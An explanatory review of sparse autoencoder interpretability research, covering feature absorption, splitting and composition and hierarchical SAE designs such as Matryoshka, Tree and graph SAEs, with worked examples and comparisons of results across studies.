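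The SAEs for the two embedding models also had latents in common. The two models' vectors lie in different spaces, so the researchers couldn't compare the latents' directions and instead compared when they fired. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE matched a latent in the Nemotron SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 matched one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared latents include ones for trade tariffs, half-angle formulas in trigonometry, and the milkvetch plant. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, lists this agreement as a separate prediction.

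Peng and colleagues suggest that different models might share a list of atoms and differ only in the direction they assign to each. But the 11,000 matches cover only 8 per cent of the dictionary, and the matched share generally fell as the dictionaries grew. Both SAEs also learned from the same texts, so some matches may reflect patterns in the text that neither model had to learn, like the readable latents that SAEs find in random models. A comparison with untrained embedding models would show how many matches arise this way.

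### Parents and children together

The basic recovery principle assumes that every atom often occurs alone, so it does not cover hierarchies. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for families of a parent atom and two child atoms, where every input that contains the parent also contains exactly one child. If the family is common enough, a dictionary recovers three latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the three atoms.

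This version does not fix the latents' directions. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$,

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c \;=\; (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for any $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero or more, the right-hand side describes the same vector with two latents that fire on exactly the same inputs as before. Only their activations and the child's direction change. If the parent and child are perpendicular, a $\lambda$ of 1.1 turns the child's direction so far that its cosine with the original is 0.67. Two SAEs could therefore agree perfectly about which texts mention labradors and still fail to match at the 0.7 threshold.

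A negative $\lambda$ corresponds to absorption. When "dog" and "labrador" are equally strong, a $\lambda$ of −1 turns the dog latent off and makes the labrador latent point along the sum of the two directions. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child can be strong while its parent is faint. The dog latent would then need a negative activation, which an SAE doesn't allow. If "labrador" is never stronger than "dog", the dog latent can still lose part of its activation, but it turns off completely only when the two are equally strong.

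To test this version, Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 words, the continents and countries of 69,182 cities, and the classification of 123,495 species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that detected it best in one half of the data, then measured their F1 score on the other half. At every level of every hierarchy, the average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

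The geography result is weaker evidence than the other two. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded one question about each city's country and another about its continent. This tested the parent and child categories on different texts, so good scores for both do not show that the two latents fire together.

The activations give better evidence of joint firing. In the largest Gemini SAE, the researchers found 114,762 pairs in which one latent (the parent) fires on most of the texts that activate another (the child), and on many other texts. One chain of latents runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Absorption has therefore not removed every general latent. A pair counted only if the parent fired on at least about 70 per cent of the child's texts. This rule allows the parent to be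 silent on some of those texts, but it would exclude any pair in which absorption was nearly complete.

### How the latent for A is lost and returns

The recovery principle also implies that a parent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this in the Gemini SAEs, among latents for the first letters of words. The table shows how often two latents, one for words starting with A and a narrower one for words starting with "ab", fired on words with four different beginnings.

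| Width | Latent | Approximate direction | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | A | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + smaller parts | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | A | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Ab | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | A | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | Ab | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Absorption appears at 2,048 latents. The "ab" latent includes part of the direction for A, and the A latent fires on only a quarter of the words that start with "ab". Similar latents cover "ap" and "as". At 131,072 latents, the A latent fires on nearly all of these words again, alongside the narrower latents.

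Peng and colleagues use latents from the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and each direction in the table is a sum of these latents. The last two rows are therefore pure by construction and do not show that the latents are indivisible. The firing rates are separate measurements.

The researchers call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. Their example is a family with a parent atom, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". Suppose the atoms are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 when present.

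| Latents available for the family | Best directions | Latents active on a text about cats | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0 |

If the dictionary has one latent for the family, that latent is a molecule that fires on every text about pets. With two latents, each child has its own molecule, and no latent covers the whole family. With three, the dictionary can have a latent for each atom, including a general one that covers the whole family again.

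In this simple version, however, the third latent is useless, because two latents already give a perfect reconstruction with fewer active. It helps only if the strengths vary. Suppose the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The molecule "pet + cat" then misses an eighth of the vectors' average squared length, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" miss nothing, provided the SAE can activate both at once. The parent therefore returns only if the dictionary is wide enough, L0 is high enough, and the strengths vary freely.

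Molecules could also explain latents with several loosely related meanings. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fires on the word "transform" and on questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. Its direction is close to a sum of 17 latents from the largest SAE. The main latents in the sum respond to the word itself, the film franchise, the general idea of change, electrical transformers, and rotations and reflections in geometry.

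Peng and colleagues give a similar account of the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which may point in similar directions because each contains the same San Francisco atom. If so, the sparsity penalty was too strong, and a large dictionary trained with a weaker penalty should separate that atom from the rest. In the Gemini SAEs, the typical cosine similarity between latents for words starting with A fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072.

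### Width or L0

These experiments changed width and L0 together. The SAE with 2,048 latents had an L0 of 32, while the one with 131,072 had an L0 of 128. To separate their effects, Peng and colleagues re-examined the first-letter latents in narrower SAEs with an L0 of 128. The A latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents.

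This agrees with the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, in which absorption in TopK dictionaries almost vanished at an L0 of 160 or more. It also means the return of the A latent is not evidence that width alone has an effect.

However, raising L0 to 128 made the latents of smaller dictionaries less persistent in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table. A 512-latent SAE with an L0 of 128 activates a quarter of its latents on every text, which is not very sparse. A possible explanation from the theory is that a small dictionary has latents for only a few of the atoms in any text, so it should need fewer active latents than a large one. But then the L0 that keeps the general A latent may be too high for the other latents in the same dictionary. The theorems assume that the dictionary uses the model's own $K$, which nobody has measured.

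### The conflict with Leask and Dorrell

Part of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Leask and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had many latents that a smaller one lacked, while Peng and colleagues found that most of a smaller dictionary's latents survived in larger ones. Both findings can be true, since the 2,974 persistent latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE would make up only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The recovery principle even requires small dictionaries to be incomplete.

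The disagreement is about which latents are composites. Leask and colleagues argue that the latents of a large dictionary are built from those of a small one. On the molecule account, small dictionaries contain mixtures that large ones separate. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* adds a theoretical objection, since an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty can never contain both a parent and a strict child. The three studies differ in several ways that could affect their conclusions.

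| | Leask and colleagues | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | One layer each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | Any | Two embedding models |
| Control of sparsity | A penalty, giving an L0 of 35 to 44 on GPT-2 | L1 penalty | A fixed maximum of 32 to 128 active latents |
| Width | 768 to 98,304 on GPT-2 | Up to unlimited | 512 to 131,072 |
| Assumptions about latents | None | None | Directions spread out (theorems only) |
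| Assumptions about strengths | None | None | Free to vary (theorems only) |

The best-supported explanation is L0. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty at every width on GPT-2, so L0 barely rose as the dictionaries grew. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the number of features present, changing the correct dictionary slightly towards mixed latents always lowers its error. The large GPT-2 dictionaries may therefore resemble the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents. Its "ab" latent looks like a composite when compared with the 512-latent SAE, which has a latent for A, and like an impure "ab" latent when compared with the 131,072-latent SAE. In that case, both studies would be describing the same kind of latent, one as a composite and the other as impure.

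A direct test would be to train wide GPT-2 dictionaries at several values of L0 and repeat the meta-SAE experiment on each. If the composites come from too low an L0, a meta-SAE should explain less of the decoder directions as L0 rises. Each dictionary would need to be trained from scratch, because when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised a toy SAE's L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong. An SAE that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 did learn the correct features.

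The type of sparsity constraint also matters. An L1 penalty rewards even a partial shift of "dog" into the labrador latent, while a fixed maximum on the number of active latents does not, so Dorrell and Peng et al. can each be right about their own objective. This difference can't explain all the results, because TopK SAEs on Gemma also showed strong absorption when their L0 was low.

The theorems also consider only dictionaries that meet the spacing condition. This excludes Dorrell's wide optimum with one latent per ray, in which neighbouring latents can be almost parallel. It also excludes any dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, if three latents can be active at once. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce the spacing condition. The low cosines among the A latents suggest that part of the largest Gemini SAE comes close to meeting it, but these cosines cover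 only 22 latents, and L0 doubled between the two widths compared.

Peng and colleagues may also not have trained dictionaries wide enough to see splitting resume. Their widest have 43 latents per dimension for Gemini and 32 for Nemotron. The GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed has 64 per dimension, and the widest one Leask and colleagues trained has 128. If general latents disappeared again at greater widths, even with a suitable L0, that would be evidence against a fixed set of features.

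None of this work tests the assumption about strengths. If "starts with A" and "starts with ab" always have the same strengths when they occur together, no L0 would make the SAE separate them. Continuous features pose a similar problem, because the two coordinates of a point on a circle determine each other almost completely and so cannot vary independently. Peng and colleagues show that the activations of twelve Gemini latents, each linked to a month, reproduce the ring formed by the days of the year, and that eight colour latents reproduce an arrangement of hues. This makes atoms compatible with such shapes. But latents that each covered a piece of a continuous curve could produce the same result, and the researchers chose these latents by inspection.

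The largest gap in this evidence is that both models produce embeddings of whole passages. The vectors inside a text-generating model change from layer to layer and also carry information that later layers need to predict the next token. Nearly all the evidence for absorption and composition comes from these internal vectors, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on them next. If the results hold there, large ordinary SAEs with a suitable L0 should keep both general and specific latents, which would reduce the need for designs that build a hierarchy into the dictionary.

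## Dictionaries that keep general and specific features together

Several research groups have redesigned SAEs so that a general latent stays active alongside more specific ones. Their designs assume that models represent concepts in hierarchies, and other researchers have tested this assumption without SAEs.

### Hierarchy in a model's output vectors

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model. There, the model compares its current state with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the best-matching tokens get the highest probabilities. The paper defines the vector for "animal" by its effect on these probabilities. Adding it to the model's state should make animal words more likely without changing how likely mammals are relative to birds. Otherwise the vector would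 mix "animal" with "mammal".

Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, because adding the vector would otherwise favour some animals over others. From this, Park and colleagues prove that

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

where each $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ is the vector for a category. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals. A labrador latent that has absorbed "dog" points in the same kind of direction, so a component shared with the parent doesn't prove that a latent is faulty.

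To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took 593 noun categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words, then measured the remaining words along that vector. The scale was set so that members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, this pattern disappeared. Both broad and narrow categories therefore have directions that also apply to words not used to find them.

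The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a forum post, reports the same right angles for categories made of random, unrelated objects, and for token vectors that no one had trained. It also reports them for joy and sadness, which we would expect to point in opposite directions. Much of this comes from a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose whitening makes the vectors of six words perpendicular, each with length 1, and someone invents a category from the first three, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The category's vector is their average, and

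$$\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3} \cdot \left(\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = 0$$

The invented category passes the test even though it means nothing. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives evidence of a hierarchy that doesn't depend on exact right angles. The first principal components of word vectors separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate finer branches. The paper predicts this pattern from how often words appear near each other in text, and finds the same pattern in language models. So the hierarchy is real, but a model could acquire it from simple statistics of its training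 text. The hierarchy also doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for each level, since three branches of maths with similar directions would form a cluster even without a general maths feature.

### How Matryoshka SAEs work

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE computes their activations once, as usual. It then reconstructs the input several times, first from a short prefix of the list, then from longer prefixes, and finally from all the latents. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

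$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, $f_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the activation and decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the decoder's offset. A small extra term revives dead latents. In the main experiment, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the full one. Early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general features.

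The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent is in the first prefix and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the first prefix reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires, the error is only 1, because only the part specific to the word is missing. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the error of every prefix that lacks the "short" latent. An ordinary SAE has only the full reconstruction, where absorption adds no error.

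The early prefixes are narrow dictionaries, however, so they are prone to hedging. Suppose again that 10 per cent of tokens start with S and 1 per cent are "short", and that the dictionary reconstructs each activation twice, once with the S latent alone and once with both latents. The total error is lowest when the S latent tilts about 3 degrees towards "short" and the "short" latent contains a small negative amount of S to compensate. This tilt is small, but a real prefix has to make up for thousands of missing features. The first prefix, with 2,048 latents, is in the range where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging.

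Giving the short prefixes less weight should reduce hedging but bring back some absorption. Bussmann and colleagues tried a version whose weights depended on how many latents each prefix added. It preserved the language model's predictions about as well as an ordinary SAE, but it had more absorption than the version with equal weights, which they kept.

### Results for Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data in which each child feature could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents turned off when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE kept them active and recovered nearly the right directions, with a little overlap between latents.

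In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a general one that fired on both names.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results for dictionaries with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

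| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores on most tests improved or held steady, while those of other designs often fell. Its slightly worse reconstruction had little effect on the language model's predictions at higher values of L0. Training took about 50 per cent longer.

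The Matryoshka design also reduces composition. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55 per cent of the variance in an ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 42 per cent in a Matryoshka SAE's. Some of the shared components in ordinary dictionaries must therefore come from the training objective. The remaining 42 per cent could be leftover composition or could reflect directions that overlap in the model itself, like Park and colleagues' vectors for "animal" and "mammal".

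The Matryoshka SAE did no better than other designs on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know the board's features in advance, and it did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues note that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses a large share of them. Still, the result suggests that the large gain on first letters may not extend to every kind of feature.

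Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. But this training does not make a dictionary unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful latents may not recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations in one step.

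Suppose the input is $2\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "labrador". If the dictionary has a latent for each, matching pursuit picks "dog" first, because its dot product with the input is 2 and the dot product for "labrador" is 1. Subtracting $2\mathbf{p}$ leaves $\mathbf{c}$, so it picks "labrador" next, and both latents are active. But if the dictionary also contains an absorbed latent that points along the whole input, matching pursuit picks that latent first, because its dot product is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Nothing is left after the subtraction, so the other two latents stay inactive. Matching pursuit can therefore use separate parent and child latents if training produces them, but it doesn't prevent absorption.

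Results on GPT-2 Small are consistent with this. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared four designs and found that the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best, but it had considerably more splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. The matching-pursuit SAE had done better on artificial data with correlated features at several levels, where Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs could not fully recover the hierarchy.

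### Explicit trees

Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs don't record which latent is the parent of which, so researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for latents that fire only when another one does. Cao and colleagues show that this rule often links unrelated latents. One latent in GPT-2 Small fires on about 20 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet the rule makes it the parent of many others. Another responds to words for times, such as "morning" and "today". The rule correctly gives it children that respond to narrower kinds of time, but also one that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fires weakly on those words.

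They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, which gives a direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ for the child's concept, and compute

$$S = \min(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\; \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}})$$

This score is high only if both decoder directions help represent the child's concept. It is much lower for the political latent than for the two real children.

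Their Tree SAE builds the links in from the start. It arranges latents in layers and gives each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only if its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer has to reconstruct the input on its own, the first two layers have to reconstruct it together, and so on. The training procedure moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

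Cao and colleagues tested these SAEs, with about 24,000 latents, on GPT-2 Small. Absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better. Far more parent–child pairs met both conditions in the Tree SAE than in the other designs. This result is partly circular, because the Tree SAE's design enforces the first condition and its loss encourages the second. Some of the built-in pairs still failed the second condition, and many latents were dead.

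H-SAE is a simpler design with two levels. A main SAE detects general concepts, and each of its latents has its own small SAE for more specific ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tested a version with 361 general latents and 16 specific latents under each.

### Consistency across a batch

The method in Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *C²R*, doesn't impose a hierarchy. It adds a penalty that looks at how latents behave over a whole batch of inputs, whereas L1 and TopK consider each input separately. The penalty is

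$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|\mathbf{z}_i\| + \|\mathbf{z}_{j(i)}\|\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of latents and $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ across the batch. The latent with the most similar decoder direction is $j(i)$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Suppose a batch has 100 texts about dogs, 20 of them about labradors, and the dog and labrador features are perpendicular, each with strength 1. The table compares separate latents with two degrees of absorption, in which the labrador latent represents either one third or all of the dog component on those 20 texts. The reconstruction is exact in all three cases.

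| | No absorption | One third | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 120 | 114.4 | 108.3 |
| Sum of lengths, $\lVert\mathbf{z}_{\text{dog}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{z}_{\text{labrador}}\rVert$ | 14.5 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Squared cosine, $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Squared cosine × sum of lengths | 0 | 1.4 | 7.6 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. The sum of lengths penalises complete absorption more than none, but its minimum is at one third, so it would still allow some absorption. Multiplying it by the squared cosine moves the minimum to no absorption. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only the sum of lengths, and only above a certain degree of absorption. In a trained dictionary, 88 per cent of 4,555 pairs with absorption met that condition.

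On Gemma 2 2B, adding the penalty to a BatchTopK SAE reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but reconstructed the activations less well. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. If Park and colleagues are right about "animal" and "mammal", such features could be common.

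### Features with more than one parent

A tree gives each latent at most one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that this leaves out necessary links, because some features depend on several general ones. Their adaptive graph SAE lets a latent have zero, one or several parents.

Their main example, from Gemma 2 2B, is a latent for people who appeal against a court's decision. It has three parents, which respond to expressions used in appeals, forms of words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and names for the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents fire on 91 per cent of the tokens where the child latent fires. The child fires on 99 per cent of the tokens where all three parents fire, but on at most 38 per cent of the tokens where any given parent fires. Removing any one parent makes the rest a clearly worse match for the child's contribution.

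Shen and colleagues find such links by comparing whole sets of parents instead of judging each link separately. A set must be active on most of the child's inputs and approximate the child's contribution better than smaller or alternative sets do. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error further than its parents can. Training then alternates between updating the latents to fit the graph and rebuilding the graph from the new latents. If a child's direction includes part of a parent's, the method moves that part back to the parent. Applying this correction once to an already trained SAE reduced one measure of absorption from 42 to 28 per cent, with almost no effect on reconstruction.

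They tested the method on artificial data with 24 features, eight with no parents, eight with one and eight with two. It found the correct parents for all 24. Tree SAE found the correct parent for two of the eight features with one parent, and could not have found both parents for any feature with two. On Gemma 2 2B, 65 per cent of the active latents had no links, and 24 per cent of those with a parent had more than one.

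Shen and colleagues then tested samples of the links. They checked whether each link held up on new text, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation to be meaningful without being told which method had produced it. About 70 per cent of the links passed all three tests, compared with 41 per cent of the links found in an ordinary SAE. The third test is the most informative, because the first two resemble the criteria that the method uses during training. For latents with one parent, 77 per cent of links passed the third test, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary SAE. For latents with several parents, the figures were 75 and 58 per cent.

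The appeals latent also shows how hard it is to separate hierarchy from composition. It fires almost exactly when its three parents fire together, just as a "blue square" latent would fire on inputs that are both blue and square. Shen and colleagues argue that it is more than a composite because adding it to its parents reduces the reconstruction error by an amount equal to 6 per cent of the activations' total squared length. This supports a separate feature, but a latent for the combination could also reduce the error if its parents combine imperfectly.

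### Requirements for a meaningful hierarchy

Each of these groups measured success differently. Grandien and colleagues drew up a common set of requirements from earlier research on taxonomies and SAEs. The table applies them to "tennis" and its child "tennis racket".

| Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent detects |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
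| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" resemble one another |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" tends to be stronger when its children are stronger |

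The researchers tested six types of SAE on images, not text. The activations came from CLIP (trained on images and captions), DINOv2 (trained on images alone), and Gemma 4 E2B (which can process both text and images). Only H-SAE specifies its own links. For the others, the researchers linked latents according to how often one fires when the other does, so the links they tested already had a fairly high activation implication.

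| SAE | Latents in the CLIP hierarchy | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | Abstractness and sibling similarity | Dominance, correlation and refinement |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | Parents and children fire together more consistently | Mostly abstract latents, with children no more specific than chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | Frequent refinement and more than two clear levels | Levels below the second differ little in specificity |
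| H-SAE | 6,137 | Frequent refinement, by design | Children often more abstract than their parents |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | None to assess | Similar latents rarely fire together |

Bussmann and colleagues designed the version with nested widths. The version with nested sparsity reconstructs each input several times from the full set of latents, with more of them active each time. The sixth type, which groups latents without nesting them, did no better than TopK.

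The weak result for nested widths may not conflict with the success of the same design on Gemma 2 2B, because the two studies measured different things. A latent can detect a first letter reliably without having any more specific latents under it. Images may also differ from text, and the researchers measured specificity by how similar a latent's images are, which is only a rough substitute for human judgement.

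Some of the hierarchies reflect the model's training more than an ordinary taxonomy. In CLIP, one latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, so the link probably comes from the word they share in captions. Another latent, for birds, includes angels, presumably because they have wings.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues describe a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. They found signs of it in TopK, Matryoshka and H-SAE dictionaries, including those with little ordinary absorption.

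Peng and colleagues' equation for parents and children implies that this can happen without changing the reconstruction. If the labrador latent's direction includes half of the dog direction, the dog latent's activation falls by half the strength of "labrador". Suppose "dog" always has a strength of 1. The dog latent's activation is then 0.9 on a text where "labrador" has a strength of 0.2, but only 0.5 where "labrador" has a strength of 1, so it activates least on the text most clearly about a labrador.

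The first-letter test can miss this partial shift because it counts a token as absorbed only if the main latents don't activate. But a detector that flags activations above a threshold would still miss the strongest specific cases, as with ordinary absorption. L1 training favours the shift, while the TopK objective favours neither the shift nor the original directions.

Some of the mismatch may be harmless. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a picture of an egg, where a model could reasonably have higher confidence that the picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect dominance and correlation to hold on average, not on every input. They also suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

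### Built-in hierarchies as evidence about the model

A hierarchy in the dictionary need not come from the model. The clearest example is H-SAE, whose design requires it to arrange latents into parents and children. It did so with all 6,137 latents in every run, but many of the children were more general than their parents. Similarly, a child in a Tree SAE never fires without its parent, whatever the model represents.

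A hierarchy is better evidence when it appears without being built in. About a third of the latents in Grandien and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAE formed a hierarchy with meaningful levels, and Peng and colleagues found many parent–child pairs in wide TopK SAEs for embedding models. These hierarchies might still reflect the data more than the model. Grandien and colleagues found similar results for CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, and they conclude that the remaining problems come from how SAEs are trained. But the similarity might also mean that all the dictionaries were picking up the same regularities in the images.

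Shuffling is one way to check whether the links in a hierarchy are meaningful. Park and colleagues shuffled token vectors among words, and *HiPACE* compared real word families with random groupings. For a hierarchical SAE, researchers could reassign children to parents at random, keeping the number of children per parent the same, and see whether the scores fall. This would detect meaningless links, but not a hierarchy that exists only in the data. To test for that, they could train the same SAE on a model with random weights.

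Neither control shows that the model uses the hierarchy, because showing that requires interventions. Shen and colleagues found the leading latent for each first letter, then added it to the model's activations or removed it. Adding latents from their graph SAE had a 14 per cent larger effect than adding those from an ordinary SAE, and removing them had a 21 per cent larger effect. Random directions and unrelated latents had almost no effect. This suggests that the graph SAE's individual latents are closer to what the model uses, but it doesn't test the links between parents and children.

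*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It studies relations such as the one between Babe Ruth and "baseball player", and treats recovering or changing the parent concept as weaker evidence than showing that an edit fits the wider hierarchy. In the dog example, replacing the labrador latent with the poodle latent should change the model's predictions about the breed but not about dogs in general. Removing the dog latent should weaken the general predictions for both breeds. If the model had only separate features for each breed, removing a "dog" direction should have no effect beyond that of removing the same amount from each breed's own direction.

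## Whether a hierarchy gives a shorter description

L0 counts how many latents are active but ignores the information needed to specify which ones. On a text about labradors, a dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" activates both, while a dictionary with absorption activates only one, so the hierarchical dictionary gives the longer description by L0. Measuring the information needed to identify the active latents, in bits, gives a fairer comparison and makes precise the idea that hierarchies describe features compactly.

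### Description length

Suppose a researcher sends a colleague an approximate copy of a model's activations by sending the dictionary once and then, for each input, the names and strengths of the active latents. The description length is the total number of bits sent. The minimum description length principle selects the dictionary with the smallest total among those whose error stays below a chosen limit.

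The idea of defining features this way appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned it into a method for choosing between SAEs. They give an approximate upper bound on the cost of one input:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary's width and $B$ is the number of bits used to encode one latent's strength. Identifying one latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, which is 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024 latents and 17 bits in one of 131,072.

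Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, allowing 7 bits for the strength of each active latent. About two-thirds of those bits identify which latents are active. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits at the same precision, although the SAE's reconstruction misses 7 per cent of the variance.

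At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. *Interpretability as Compression* puts the description length for this dictionary at 13,993 bits, but the paper's formula gives only 2,006, with 1,999 for the latent's name and 7 for its strength. In the comments on the forum version, they explain that they multiplied the 1,999 bits by 7. The SAE has the shortest description either way, but its lead over this dictionary is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

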